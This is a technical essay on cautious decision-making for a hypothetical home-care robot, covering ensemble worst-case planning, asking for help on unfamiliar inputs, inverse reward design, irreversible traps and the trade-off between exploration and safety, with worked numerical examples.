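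Suppose the robot has helped the woman over a raised door sill 500 times. Nine crossings in ten go well and are worth 3, and one in ten makes her stumble and is worth −6. All the models have learned this and give the crossing an expected value of 2.1, so the k-of-N rule selects it over a wait worth 0.5, whatever k is. An agent that judged actions by the worst tenth of their outcomes would value the crossing at −6 and refuse, which may well be right for a frail person. The robot therefore needs limits on the cost or probability of harm as well as caution about unfamiliar states, because those limits also apply to dangers it knows well.

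Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can be used to account for chance or for the agent's lack of knowledge, so papers that use it are easy to misread. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), for instance, applies it to a policy's returns, and so addresses chance. This training gives an agent no particular reason to slow down when it meets something new.

Caution also differs from obeying a constraint. A limit on falls works only if somebody has defined the hazard beforehand, and nobody can list every hazard in a home. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, got an agent to avoid a region that no constraint covered. The agent's task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, and they had deleted from its data every case in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. When they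 subtracted a penalty for disagreement among its models from the predicted reward, the agent spent less time in the deleted region and also received less reward. However, their penalty is less precise than the k-of-N rule. It makes an unfamiliar state less attractive even if every model predicts a good result there, and by the definition above such a state doesn't require caution.

Caution is not the same as doing nothing, because waiting is also an action whose consequences the models have to predict. In the theoretical model of *Learning When Not to Learn*, an agent may abstain at any time for a reward of exactly 0, while acting can be arbitrarily bad, so abstaining is always the safe choice. That suits a program that can leave a case alone without harm. Suppose instead that the woman is already halfway out of her chair and that all five models predict a value of −8 for waiting, because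 she would drop back. The robot should now take her arm at every setting of k, since even the lowest estimate for that action is −6.

### Clothes and letters after a training in digits

The fullest demonstration that an agent can learn caution comes from image tasks without robots. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained agents on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Each agent could choose among eleven actions. Ten named a digit and gave a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, which the researchers think of as asking for help, always gave a reward of 0.25. They then tested the agents, without rewards or further learning, on pictures of clothing and letters, which had never appeared in training.

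A person who has played this game with digits and then sees a boot will probably take the safe action, which gives a certain reward of 0.25. An ordinary learner takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so a single overconfident prediction above 0.25 for any of the ten digits makes it pass over the safe action. It chose the safe action on under 2 per cent of the clothing pictures. The cautious agents drew on 2,000 networks, each trained separately to predict the rewards. The 1-of-20 policy drew 20 networks in each of 100 rounds and planned for the worst one. It chose the safe action on 89 per cent of the clothing pictures and 68 per cent of the letters.

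Those figures come from treating each picture as a separate problem. When one policy had to cover all the clothing pictures, the share fell to 29 per cent, and on letters even the most cautious policies reached only about 6 per cent. The networks are the same in both cases, but over thousands of pictures the rule picks the network under which the policy does worst on average, and a network that predicts a bad result for one boot may predict a good one for the next. The robot therefore has to search for the worst models again at each risky moment, because a model that predicts little harm over a whole morning may be the one that predicts a fall from this chair.

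Caution slightly reduced the share of familiar digits named correctly. The single-picture 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 2.8 per cent of them, named 96.9 per cent correctly and got about 0.3 per cent wrong. The policy that used the plain average named 99.4 per cent correctly and got about 0.6 per cent wrong. When the researchers raised the reward for help to 0.5, the cautious agents asked for it on nearly all the unfamiliar pictures, but the share of familiar digits on which the 1-of-20 policy asked also rose, to 7.6 per cent. With a reward of 0.1, the agents asked less often on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

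The letters on which the policy did not ask were mostly o, s, i, l, j and z. The networks agreed about them because they look like the digits 0, 5, 1 and 2. Calling an "o" a zero does no harm, but the same kind of agreement hid the danger of the waxed floor.

The networks' agreement about the eleventh action deserves the same suspicion. In an earlier version of the work, Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute it to the action's reward, which never varied, so training pushes every network towards predicting the same constant for any picture. The networks all predict 0.25 for boots too, although they never saw that reward given for a boot. The guess is sensible, and nothing in this test could contradict it. If a robot's models all learned from people who could hear it that asking is harmless, they would agree just as closely that asking is harmless with a woman who had taken out her hearing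 aids.

### When no action is always safe

In the first task, a designer could have produced the same behaviour more simply by adding a detector for unfamiliar pictures and a rule to choose action eleven whenever it detected one. The next tasks rule this out. Mohammedalamen and colleagues removed the help action and numbered the digits' actions a from 0 to 9, with a reward of a + 1 for a correct answer and −(a + 2)/9 for a wrong one. Answering "nine" can earn 10 or lose 1.22, while answering "zero" can earn 1 or lose 0.22. If all digits are equally common, blindly repeating any one answer earns −0.1 on average, so an agent that considers only average reward has no reason to prefer one over another. When shown clothing, the 1-of-10 and 1-of-20 policies nevertheless moved towards the low numbers, where an error loses less, although no one had specified that low numbers were safer.

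Another version restored the help action but made its reward depend on a signal. With the signal on, asking for help earned 0.05, which is better than any wrong answer. With it off, asking earned −1.22, as bad as the worst mistake. On unfamiliar pictures, the cautious agents asked for help far more often than the others when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked and chose low numbers instead. Caution reduced accuracy on familiar digits more in this version. With the signal on, the single-picture 1-of-20 policy named only 84 per cent of them correctly, against 99 per cent for the plain average. It asked for help on 10 per cent and got the rest wrong, presumably because low answers seemed to carry little risk even on digits it could have read.

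The last task involves planning over several steps. A car drives up a small grid with two lanes and a shoulder on each side. It sees two squares ahead but can move up to three squares per step. It earns 1 point for each square it advances, loses 2 points for each square off the road, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only on the shoulders during training, but they also appeared on the road in the test.

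Policies that used the ensemble's plain average almost always drove at full speed. More cautious settings made the car drive more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. Training contained no collisions on the road, so the data didn't show how they would be penalized. Some networks in the ensemble extended the penalty from the shoulder to the road and others did not. The cautious policies slowed down because they planned for the networks that predicted the worst outcomes. If no network had extended the penalty, these policies would have driven at full speed too. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that robust planning produces caution only if the agent is uncertain about the right things.

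### Caution with little data and over many steps

An agent has to learn from data which outcomes are uncertain and which are certain. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first task with slightly noisy rewards and only 1 per cent of the digits, or 600 pictures. Planning for worse networks then no longer made the agent ask for help more often on unfamiliar pictures. The networks had too little training data to learn that the eleventh action, asking for help, gives a small, steady reward, so their estimates for it were as uncertain as for the other actions. With 10 per cent of the digits, the agent again asked for help more often on unfamiliar pictures, and the effect was even stronger than with all the digits. A robot in a new home, where nearly everything is unfamiliar at first, may likewise not yet have learned which of its actions are safe. Its designer would have to supply that knowledge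 through earlier training or a fallback policy.

All these agents also had an exact model of the transitions, meaning how their actions would change the world, and were uncertain only about the rewards. Whether a woman pulls away from a hand is a question about transitions. For a single decision, the designer can include this uncertainty in the value of the action, as the five models at the start do. Over a whole walk the problem is much harder, because each step gives evidence about which model is right, so the best policy depends on everything that has happened so far. In Chen and Bowling's insulin task, with nine states, three actions and three decisions, a policy has to cover 27 decision points if only the rewards are uncertain and 6,813 if the transitions are too. With ten decisions the numbers would be 90 and about 71 trillion.

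The usual way to avoid such growth is dynamic programming, which works backwards and computes the value of each state from the values of the states after it. Benyamine and colleagues prove that when the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown, only the pure worst case and the pure best case allow this method within a broad class of risk measures, which rules out conditional value at risk. A designer who wants moderate caution has to use other methods, such as adding information about the past to the state or improving the policy by gradient steps, without the guarantees of dynamic programming.

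### Not knowing which events are harmful

A robot can predict the result of an action perfectly even when its reward function leaves out the harm that result would do. Suppose a robot is bringing a woman tea, and her walking stick is in its path. It can move the stick to the far wall and reach her in 5 seconds, or go around it and reach her in 9. Its models all predict the same final position for the stick, so their disagreement is zero. The reward function subtracts one point per second and has no term for moving the stick, because the designer wrote it for a simulator without walking sticks. Moving the stick therefore scores four points higher, though the woman may then be unable to reach it.

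Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the reward it was given as evidence of what its designer wanted. In their example a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass, and never thinks of lava. The robot later meets lava, and a literal reading of the reward sends it straight through. Their remedy starts from an assumption about designers, that they tend to write rewards which produce good behaviour in the settings they had in mind:

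P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β V)

V is the intended reward that the robot earns in the training environment when it acts on the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intended reward, given the written one. In a training world without lava, V is the same whether the designer hates lava or loves it, so the written reward carries no information about the designer's view of lava. The robot remains as uncertain about that as it was at the start.

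Suppose the same reasoning leaves the robot with five equally likely values for a stick out of reach: −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward moves the stick, scoring −5 rather than the −9 for going round, as it would if it had no doubts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, planning for the expected reward amounts to planning with the average reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. Under the 2-of-5 rule, which averages the two worst values, moving the stick is worth −5 − 7.5 = −12.5, so the robot goes round.

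That answer depends on how the designer records the stick's position. Suppose the designer had recorded "stick within reach" instead of "stick out of reach", with the same five values. The uncertainty would then apply to going round, which would be worth −9 − 7.5 = −16.5, so the robot would move the stick. Rewards are meaningful only relative to one another, so a cautious planner needs a reference point for measuring loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several. Measuring from the initial state makes a robot stay put when it is very unsure, which is sensible beside lava but not in the middle of a lift. In their tests, the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best as the reference.

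Their experiments used small grid worlds in which lava appeared only after training. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. It also did well when it saw only a list of 50 raw measurements and the designer had fitted the reward to examples of dirt, grass and targets. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of those three kinds and the designer attached the reward to the labels. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the labels, and work out how uncertain to be about that sum. Choosing the worst reward function at each step was much safer than choosing it once for a whole route, because no single sampled function then had to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain. The cautious agents in the digit task showed the same difference between single pictures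 and thousands of pictures.

The method works only if the robot's candidate rewards include one close to the intended reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. Later work also plans against many rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every reward function that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise treats the true reward as unknown to the agent, because it is too complex to specify exactly.

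Uncertainty about rewards also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot in the lava world would steer around an unexpected pot of gold. They expected that the solution would be to use the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask its designer.

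## The argument for caution in unfamiliar states

Caution has a price even when it works. The cautious agents in the digit task asked for help with pictures they could have named, and a robot that steers around unexpected lava also steers around unexpected gold. The argument for accepting such losses has five premises:

1. Some harms are permanent.
2. In an unfamiliar state, the agent's data do not show which actions cause them.
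3. A learned policy acts there anyway, by extrapolating from the states it knows.
4. Small risks add up over many trials.
5. A less risky option exists, at a tolerable cost.

If all five hold, an agent in an unfamiliar state should take the less risky action even when another has a higher predicted reward.

### Permanent harm and the ergodicity assumption

Much of reinforcement learning theory contradicts premise 1 by assuming ergodicity, which means that an agent can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, criticize researchers for presenting this assumption as a harmless technicality, since most physical systems would break before exploring much. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

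The assumption matters because theorists usually want an agent's regret, its total shortfall against the best policy, to grow more slowly than time. An agent that loses one point on each of its first 100 steps and none afterwards has an average loss of 0.1 after 1,000 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that makes this goal impossible to achieve once the agent has entered it. If the agent earns 0 per step in the trap and could have earned 1 outside it, its average loss does not approach zero.

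Theorists mostly avoid the problem of traps by assumption. Some assume that there are none, some return the agent to its starting state after every episode, and others compare the agent only with the best it can still do from its current state. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that, by this last measure, an agent that has ruined everything counts as successful, since no action open to it is better than any other. A robot that broke a woman's hip would have a perfect record from the next day on if it then brought her every meal on time. They conclude that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

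A roboticist may object that a robot can learn in a simulator, where it can drop a simulated person many times and be reset before it ever touches a human being. But this training protects the woman only from mistakes the simulator can represent, and resetting the robot in her home would not undo an injury to her. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will always meet new situations after they leave the laboratory. Premise 1 is therefore still true, but it applies only to the learning that has to happen with her, where mistakes can cause permanent harm.

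### "Heaven or Hell"

Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Trying one action would show the agent where it leads, but the agent could not then undo its choice.

Kosoy gives a version in which the loss is easy to calculate. In one world, action a earns 1 point per step for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, while a single b leads to a permanent trap where every reward is 0. In a second world, a and b swap roles. Let p be the probability that the agent starts with a, which is the same in both worlds because the agent has seen nothing that could tell them apart. Over T steps, it loses on average at least (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These bounds add up to T, so whatever algorithm the agent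 uses, it loses at least T/2 on average in at least one of the worlds.

An agent also needs to know which remedy for a mistake will work, not just that one exists. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a state from which the agent can certainly return, but by one route in half of the worlds it considers possible and by another in the rest. They call entering this state unsafe because the agent would not know which route to take. A robot would face this problem if it lowered a woman to the floor, knowing that she could get up by rolling onto her good hip but not knowing which hip that was.

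A care robot in a real home can start with some knowledge. Its designers know that floors are hard and that people can fall backwards into chairs, and they can build this in before the first morning. Kosoy grants that the knowledge needed for any task a person can do already exists, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, which makes it difficult to get into the algorithm. Much of what the robot doesn't know is also harmless, such as how strong the woman likes her tea, which it can find out by making her a cup.

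This objection shows that premise 2 is false of most actions in most new homes. The premise still holds for some actions, such as pulling on an arm that the robot has never pulled. Prior knowledge can also create the danger. A robot whose designers have taught it that floors that look alike behave alike will walk straight onto the waxed one. But caution also requires prior knowledge. In "Heaven or Hell" neither action is the cautious one, and an agent can prefer the safer option only if something has already taught it which option is safer.

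### Acting on extrapolation

A policy returns an action for every state, including states unlike anything in its data. The ordinary learner in the digit task named a digit for almost every picture of clothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* starts from the assumption that a policy works well on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably on unfamiliar ones.

A robot has to extrapolate because it never meets exactly the same state twice, and its extrapolations are often right. The same paper limits how wrong they can be by assuming that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between two inputs. Suppose that the reward for helping the woman up from her usual chair is 0.8 and that L is 2. For a chair at distance 0.3, the reward is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At distance 1, it could be as low as −1.2. The lower bound reaches zero at a distance of 0.4. Beyond that, helping may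 still be right, but the past data no longer rule out harm. These bounds depend on having the right L and a measure of distance that includes everything that matters, such as friction.

The paper also proves that an algorithm which always acts in the first round, whatever it observes, can have infinite expected regret. In the proof, acting gets worse by L for each unit of distance, and the inputs come from a distribution with an infinite average distance, so the average loss is infinite. In a living room, there is a limit to how unfamiliar a state can be, but a few very strange states can still account for most of the expected harm, and a policy that never checks for strangeness acts in all of them.

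Premise 3 is the easiest of the five for an engineer to make false. The engineer can give the policy an action for stopping or calling someone, triggered by an uncertainty estimate. How well this works depends on how good the estimate is.

### Small risks over many trials

If a robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of harming someone on each lift, and the risks are independent, the chance that it harms someone at least once in 1,000 lifts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A robot doing ten lifts a day reaches 1,000 in 100 days. To keep the chance of any harm over those lifts below 1 per cent, the robot would need a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per lift.

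*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) bases its theory on an agent that tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. Because the chances are multiplied rather than added, a zero in any round makes the whole product zero, and good rounds cannot make up for it.

A robot that takes the route with the higher average reward per trip can earn less over its lifetime. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so the direct route looks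 better if only single trips are compared. But a destroyed robot earns nothing more. On average, it completes 99 direct trips before it is destroyed, earning 8,910 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" here in a second sense, to describe a reward whose average across many robots at one moment equals its average for one robot over a long time. The two averages differ when a robot can be permanently lost. A manufacturer may care about the average over a thousand homes, but the woman in each home is affected only by what her own robot does over time.

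The number of trips matters too. If each robot made only 20 trips, the direct route would have the higher expected total, at about 1,622 points against 1,600. The safe route overtakes it at 23 trips. Premise 4 is therefore weak for a machine that takes a risk only a few times.

The figure of 63 per cent also depends on the risks of separate lifts being independent, which they often are not when the risk comes from ignorance. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a woman's shoulder cannot bear any pull. If the first lift does not injure her, later lifts will not either, so the risk over 1,000 lifts is still 0.1 per cent. Over first lifts with 1,000 different women, the chance of at least one injury would be 63 per cent. Practice can also reduce the risk. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and halves with every lift, the total over any number of lifts stays below 0.2 per cent. Small risks therefore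 add up most reliably when they come from chance, or when the agent keeps meeting new people and new states.

### An agent that tries everything

Some agents are designed to keep trying new things forever, so that they are guaranteed to find the best behaviour in any world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous world.

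They consider every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Such a world need not be a Markov decision process, and its rules may change next Tuesday. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these worlds, its prospects approach the best possible ones as time goes on:

V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

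Here h is the history so far, V^π(h) is the agent's expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V\*(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. The requirement is much weaker than low regret, because the comparison starts from the agent's current situation and so an agent in a trap passes the test.

An agent can achieve strong asymptotic optimality. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent called Inq that does so by exploring more when it expects to learn more. Kim and Lee (2026) pursued a similar aim in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proving that an agent without an explicit model of its environment comes within any chosen margin of the optimum.

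The theorem's only condition is the "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's expected future reward in the true world does not approach the maximum of 1. The agent may occasionally receive the highest reward, but no course of action keeps its rewards near the maximum permanently. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either see any given event happen or lose access to it. Losing access means that, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with more than a negligible probability.

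If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues use the word "incapacitated" because a robot or a person who could no longer do anything self-destructive would have lost many ordinary abilities. If the event is instead a person breaking a hip, either the hip breaks or the robot ends up unable to break one.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often if the opportunity keeps coming up. Suppose it tried some plan, such as letting go halfway through a lift, exactly five times and never again. Consider a second world that is identical to the true one until the sixth attempt, after which every reward is maximal forever. A program can describe this world, so the agent has to do well in it too. But the agent never makes a sixth attempt, so its experiences and behavior are the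 same in both worlds. Each time the opportunity comes up in the second world, the agent could reach a value of 1 by making a sixth attempt, but its own value stays below 1 by the "No Heaven" assumption. The gap between these values never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

The second step is to calculate how the risk compounds over repeated attempts. If destruction stays accessible, some plan has a probability of at least ε of causing it on each attempt. The agent survives n attempts with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. If ε is 0.1 per cent, this upper limit is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

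Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, but he never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The theorem does not cover agents with more modest aims. Its proof depends on a world in which dropping a sixth patient brings paradise, so it does not apply if the designer lets the agent dismiss such worlds from the start. Practical algorithms come with no guarantee for all computable worlds, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. Cohen and colleagues also show that an agent can learn to do at least as well as a human helper while leaving exploration to the helper.

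The theorem also puts no bound on how long the disaster takes. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t. It explores infinitely often, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. If each exploration carries a 0.1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, but the chance that this has happened reaches one half only after roughly 10³⁰¹ steps, far longer than any robot will run. For a machine with a working life of ten years, the theorem is a reason not to ask for a guarantee of finding the best behaviour in every possible world, and the actual danger depends on how often the robot explores and what it tries.

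### The ideal Bayesian agent

A decision theorist may find this caution unnecessary. An ideal Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possible world, updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. That calculation covers all future trials, so it already includes the harm of a permanent injury, weighted by its probability, and the value of whatever the agent might learn. Any further caution would count the same risk twice and make the agent reject actions that are worth their risk.

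The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It gives every computable world some probability and favours those that short programs can describe. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI implicitly settles the trade-off between exploring and using what it knows, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not apply to AIXI because, as *AIXIjs* (2017) explains, a Bayesian agent of this kind is not asymptotically optimal. It eventually decides that the expected payoff does not justify more exploration.

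Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this step never comes. The agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to the second action giving 1 from the beginning. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the first action has a value of 0.5. Trying the second action once, and keeping to it if it gives 1, has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the second action never gives 1 rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has a value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring permanently. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for such an agent to decide that exploring is not worth the risk.

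But how cautious the agent is depends on the probabilities it starts with. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any policy. Suppose the policy is to stay on the charger. The prior favours a world that looks ordinary while the robot stays there but gives zero reward forever once it leaves. In one case of their construction, this world has a probability of 91 per cent and the ordinary worlds share the other 9. Leaving is then worth at most 0.09, so the robot stays as long as staying is worth more than 0.1. Nothing it observes on the charger can change these probabilities, because both kinds of world predict the same observations until it leaves.

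A prior can also err in the other direction. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a common way to add exploration and repair bad priors. The agent regularly draws one world from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. This makes it asymptotically optimal on average, so the theorem applies to it again.

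Besides, no robot is an ideal Bayesian. AIXI is not computable, and a real robot relies on a handful of networks that can understate uncertainty many times over. If none of five networks detects wax on the floor, multiplying their probabilities by the harm from a fall gives a confident but wrong estimate of the risk. Some extra caution compensates for such errors without counting any risk twice.

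Designers can also build caution into the Bayesian calculation. Ebtekar and Cohen let the agent believe that rewards as low as −L are possible, even though actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose L is 100 and familiar behaviour reliably earns 0.9. A new plan that would otherwise earn 1 is worth trying only if the chance of −100 is below about 0.1 per cent. After long and good experience, the agent can be that sure that familiar behaviour is safe, but it can seldom be that sure of anything new. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) have the agent plan for the worst of a set of plausible world models. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event.

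*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) offers a bound on harm that does not average over theories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment:

P(harm) ≤ max over i of P(i | data) × P(harm | i) / (δ × P(i\*))

Here i indexes the theories the agent considers, and P(i\*) is the probability it gave the true theory before seeing any data. If P(i\*) is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, the denominator is 0.01. A theory with a remaining probability of one in a thousand that predicts harm half the time then raises the bound to at least 5 per cent but adds only 0.05 per cent to the average. The designer has to guess P(i\*), since nobody knows which theory is true.

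The Bayesian objection does weaken premise 4. If an agent's calculations already include every time it will take a risk, it needs no extra caution to account for how those risks add up. There is still a case for caution about the agent's own probability estimates, and it is strongest where they are based on the least data.

### When waiting is the riskier choice

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, the agent can always abstain without penalty, which makes premise 5 true by definition. A carer would dispute that premise, because a woman left without help may try to stand alone. The harm from waiting can be permanent, and it accumulates just as the harm from acting does. Suppose a lift by the robot carries a 0.1 per cent risk of a fall and standing up alone carries a 0.5 per cent risk. If the robot refuses 1,000 lifts and she stands up alone each time, the chance of at least one fall is 99 per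 cent, compared with 63 per cent if the robot lifts her each time. She would be injured more often under a rule that made the robot hold back whenever its own action carried some risk.

The argument for caution holds against this objection only if "less risky" refers to what happens to the woman, whatever causes it. Somebody then has to check premise 5 for each state. It is plausible before a lift begins, when she is sitting securely and a neighbour can come within minutes. It is false halfway through the lift, and doubtful at three in the morning with nobody to call. Designers can make it true more often, for example by arranging for someone to be on call, but the robot cannot assume that it is true.

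Waiting also has a drawback that a comparison of single lifts leaves out. *Learning When Not to Learn* proves that if every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss will shrink. For example, acting might be worth either 1 point in each of 1,000 rounds or −999 points in each. An agent that always abstains gives up 1,000 points if acting is safe, but a single action loses 999 points if it isn't. The agent that abstains never sees the result of acting, so after 1,000 rounds it still doesn't know whether acting is safe.

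## When gathering information is worth the risk to people

An agent can sometimes find out whether an action is safe without taking it. Suppose a robot in a care home is 90 per cent sure that a resident can bear weight on her legs this morning. Helping her stand is worth 10 if she can bear weight and −100 if she cannot, because she would fall. On average, helping is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Calling a carer is worth 2 either way, so the robot should call one.

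The robot could also ask her. Suppose a question costs 1, for the time and bother, and her answer settles the matter. The robot then helps her in the nine cases out of ten in which she can stand, and calls the carer in the tenth:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 8.2

The value of information is the expected value of the best decision after learning something, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. Here it is 9.2 − 2 = 7.2, far more than the robot loses by asking. The answer is valuable only because it can change what the robot does. If the robot's estimated probability that she could stand were above about 99 per cent, it would do better to help without asking. If the estimate were below 12.5 per cent, it would do better to call the carer at once.

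A resident may not be able to say how strong her legs are today. The robot could test them by letting her rise a few centimetres while it carries part of her weight. Suppose this test also lowers the reward by 1 and shows for certain whether she can bear weight, but makes her fall with probability q if she cannot. Its value is then 8.2 − 10.2q. Asking her has the same value if she wrongly says she can stand with probability q when she cannot, since the robot would then lift her and she would fall.

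### Trading harm against benefit, or capping it

The test is better than calling the carer for any q up to about 0.61. At that limit, she falls in about six tests out of 100. A designer who allows at most one fall in 1,000 tests needs 0.1 × q to be no more than 0.001, so q can be at most 0.01. Weighing the test against the call therefore permits about 60 times as many falls as the designer's cap.

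The gap widens if the robot can use what it learns more than once. Suppose her condition stays the same for two mornings, and the carer takes over after any fall. Calling the carer both times is worth 4. Lifting her on the first morning to see what happens is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100 + 2) = 8.2. Lifting her is now the better choice, which it was not for a single lift, because the first lift shows whether the second will succeed. She still has a 10 per cent chance of falling.

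A larger penalty for a fall would not always stop the robot from lifting the resident to see what happens, because any finite penalty can be outweighed if enough later benefit depends on the answer. A defender of trading can reply that −100 was too small, and that the designer should write down the right penalty and let the robot calculate. At q = 0.05, for example, a designer who obeys the cap and calls the carer is acting as if the penalty were at least 1,238 points. Even with that penalty, lifting her to find out scores better than calling the carer once the result holds for 18 mornings. A manufacturer with thousands of robots could also count the benefit to every other resident.

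In *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review that compares engineering with neuroscience, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) suggest that the choice depends on the kind of harm. Reward may compensate for some harms, but they think severe injury, which surely includes a broken hip, is better handled with a fixed limit. However, they also cite theoretical work in which stricter limits slow the learning of rewards.

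The cap also requires much better estimates. Suppose the robot believes that q is 0.01 when it is really 0.2. The test is still worth 6.2, so weighing benefit against harm leads to the same decision, but falls are 20 times as frequent as the cap allows. Showing by trial, with 95 per cent confidence, that falls are rarer than one in 1,000 tests would take about 3,000 tests in a row without a fall. No single resident can take part in that many, so the estimate has to come largely from simulators, physics and data from other people. Few benchmarks measure whether robots can make such estimates. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 benchmarks and found only five that explicitly assess whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions.

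### Optimism about the unknown

Working out the value of information is easy for one question on one morning. Over a long task with many unknowns it is usually impractical, and many algorithms instead treat the unknown as good, as R-max does. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. In the version that O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, describes, the agent converts its ignorance directly into value. If its beliefs about an action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the action counts as worth

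μ + σ²/(2τ)

where a smaller τ makes the agent more optimistic.

Suppose the robot's familiar pull from the front has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and standing at the woman's side has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4. With τ at 2, the pull is valued at 5.06 and the side position at 7, so the robot tries the side. If the new position is good, the robot has found a better method. If it is mediocre, a few trials shrink the standard deviation to 1, the value drops to 3.25, and the robot goes back to pulling.

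Random exploration is far slower than optimistic exploration when success takes many steps. An agent choosing at random between two options will make 20 correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts, while an optimistic agent seeks out whatever it has not yet tried. O'Donoghue acknowledges that some of the most impressive results in reinforcement learning came from simple random variation, but those agents had enormous numbers of trials. A robot cannot practice helping a woman out of her chair a million times, so fast learning is worth more in a home than in a video game.

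Unfortunately, caution lowers the value of the same uncertain actions that optimism favors. A cautious robot that values each action at two standard deviations below its mean gives the pull a 4 and the side position a −5, so it keeps pulling. O'Donoghue's guarantees apply to tasks in which every episode starts afresh, so they do not cover lasting injuries.

An agent can compromise by being optimistic about reward and cautious about harm, but Vignola and colleagues point out that the set of policies it knows to be safe may then never grow to include the best one. Optimism about reward does not necessarily lead the agent to the data that would prove more policies safe, so it may need a separate reason to collect information.

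### A bonus or a minimum

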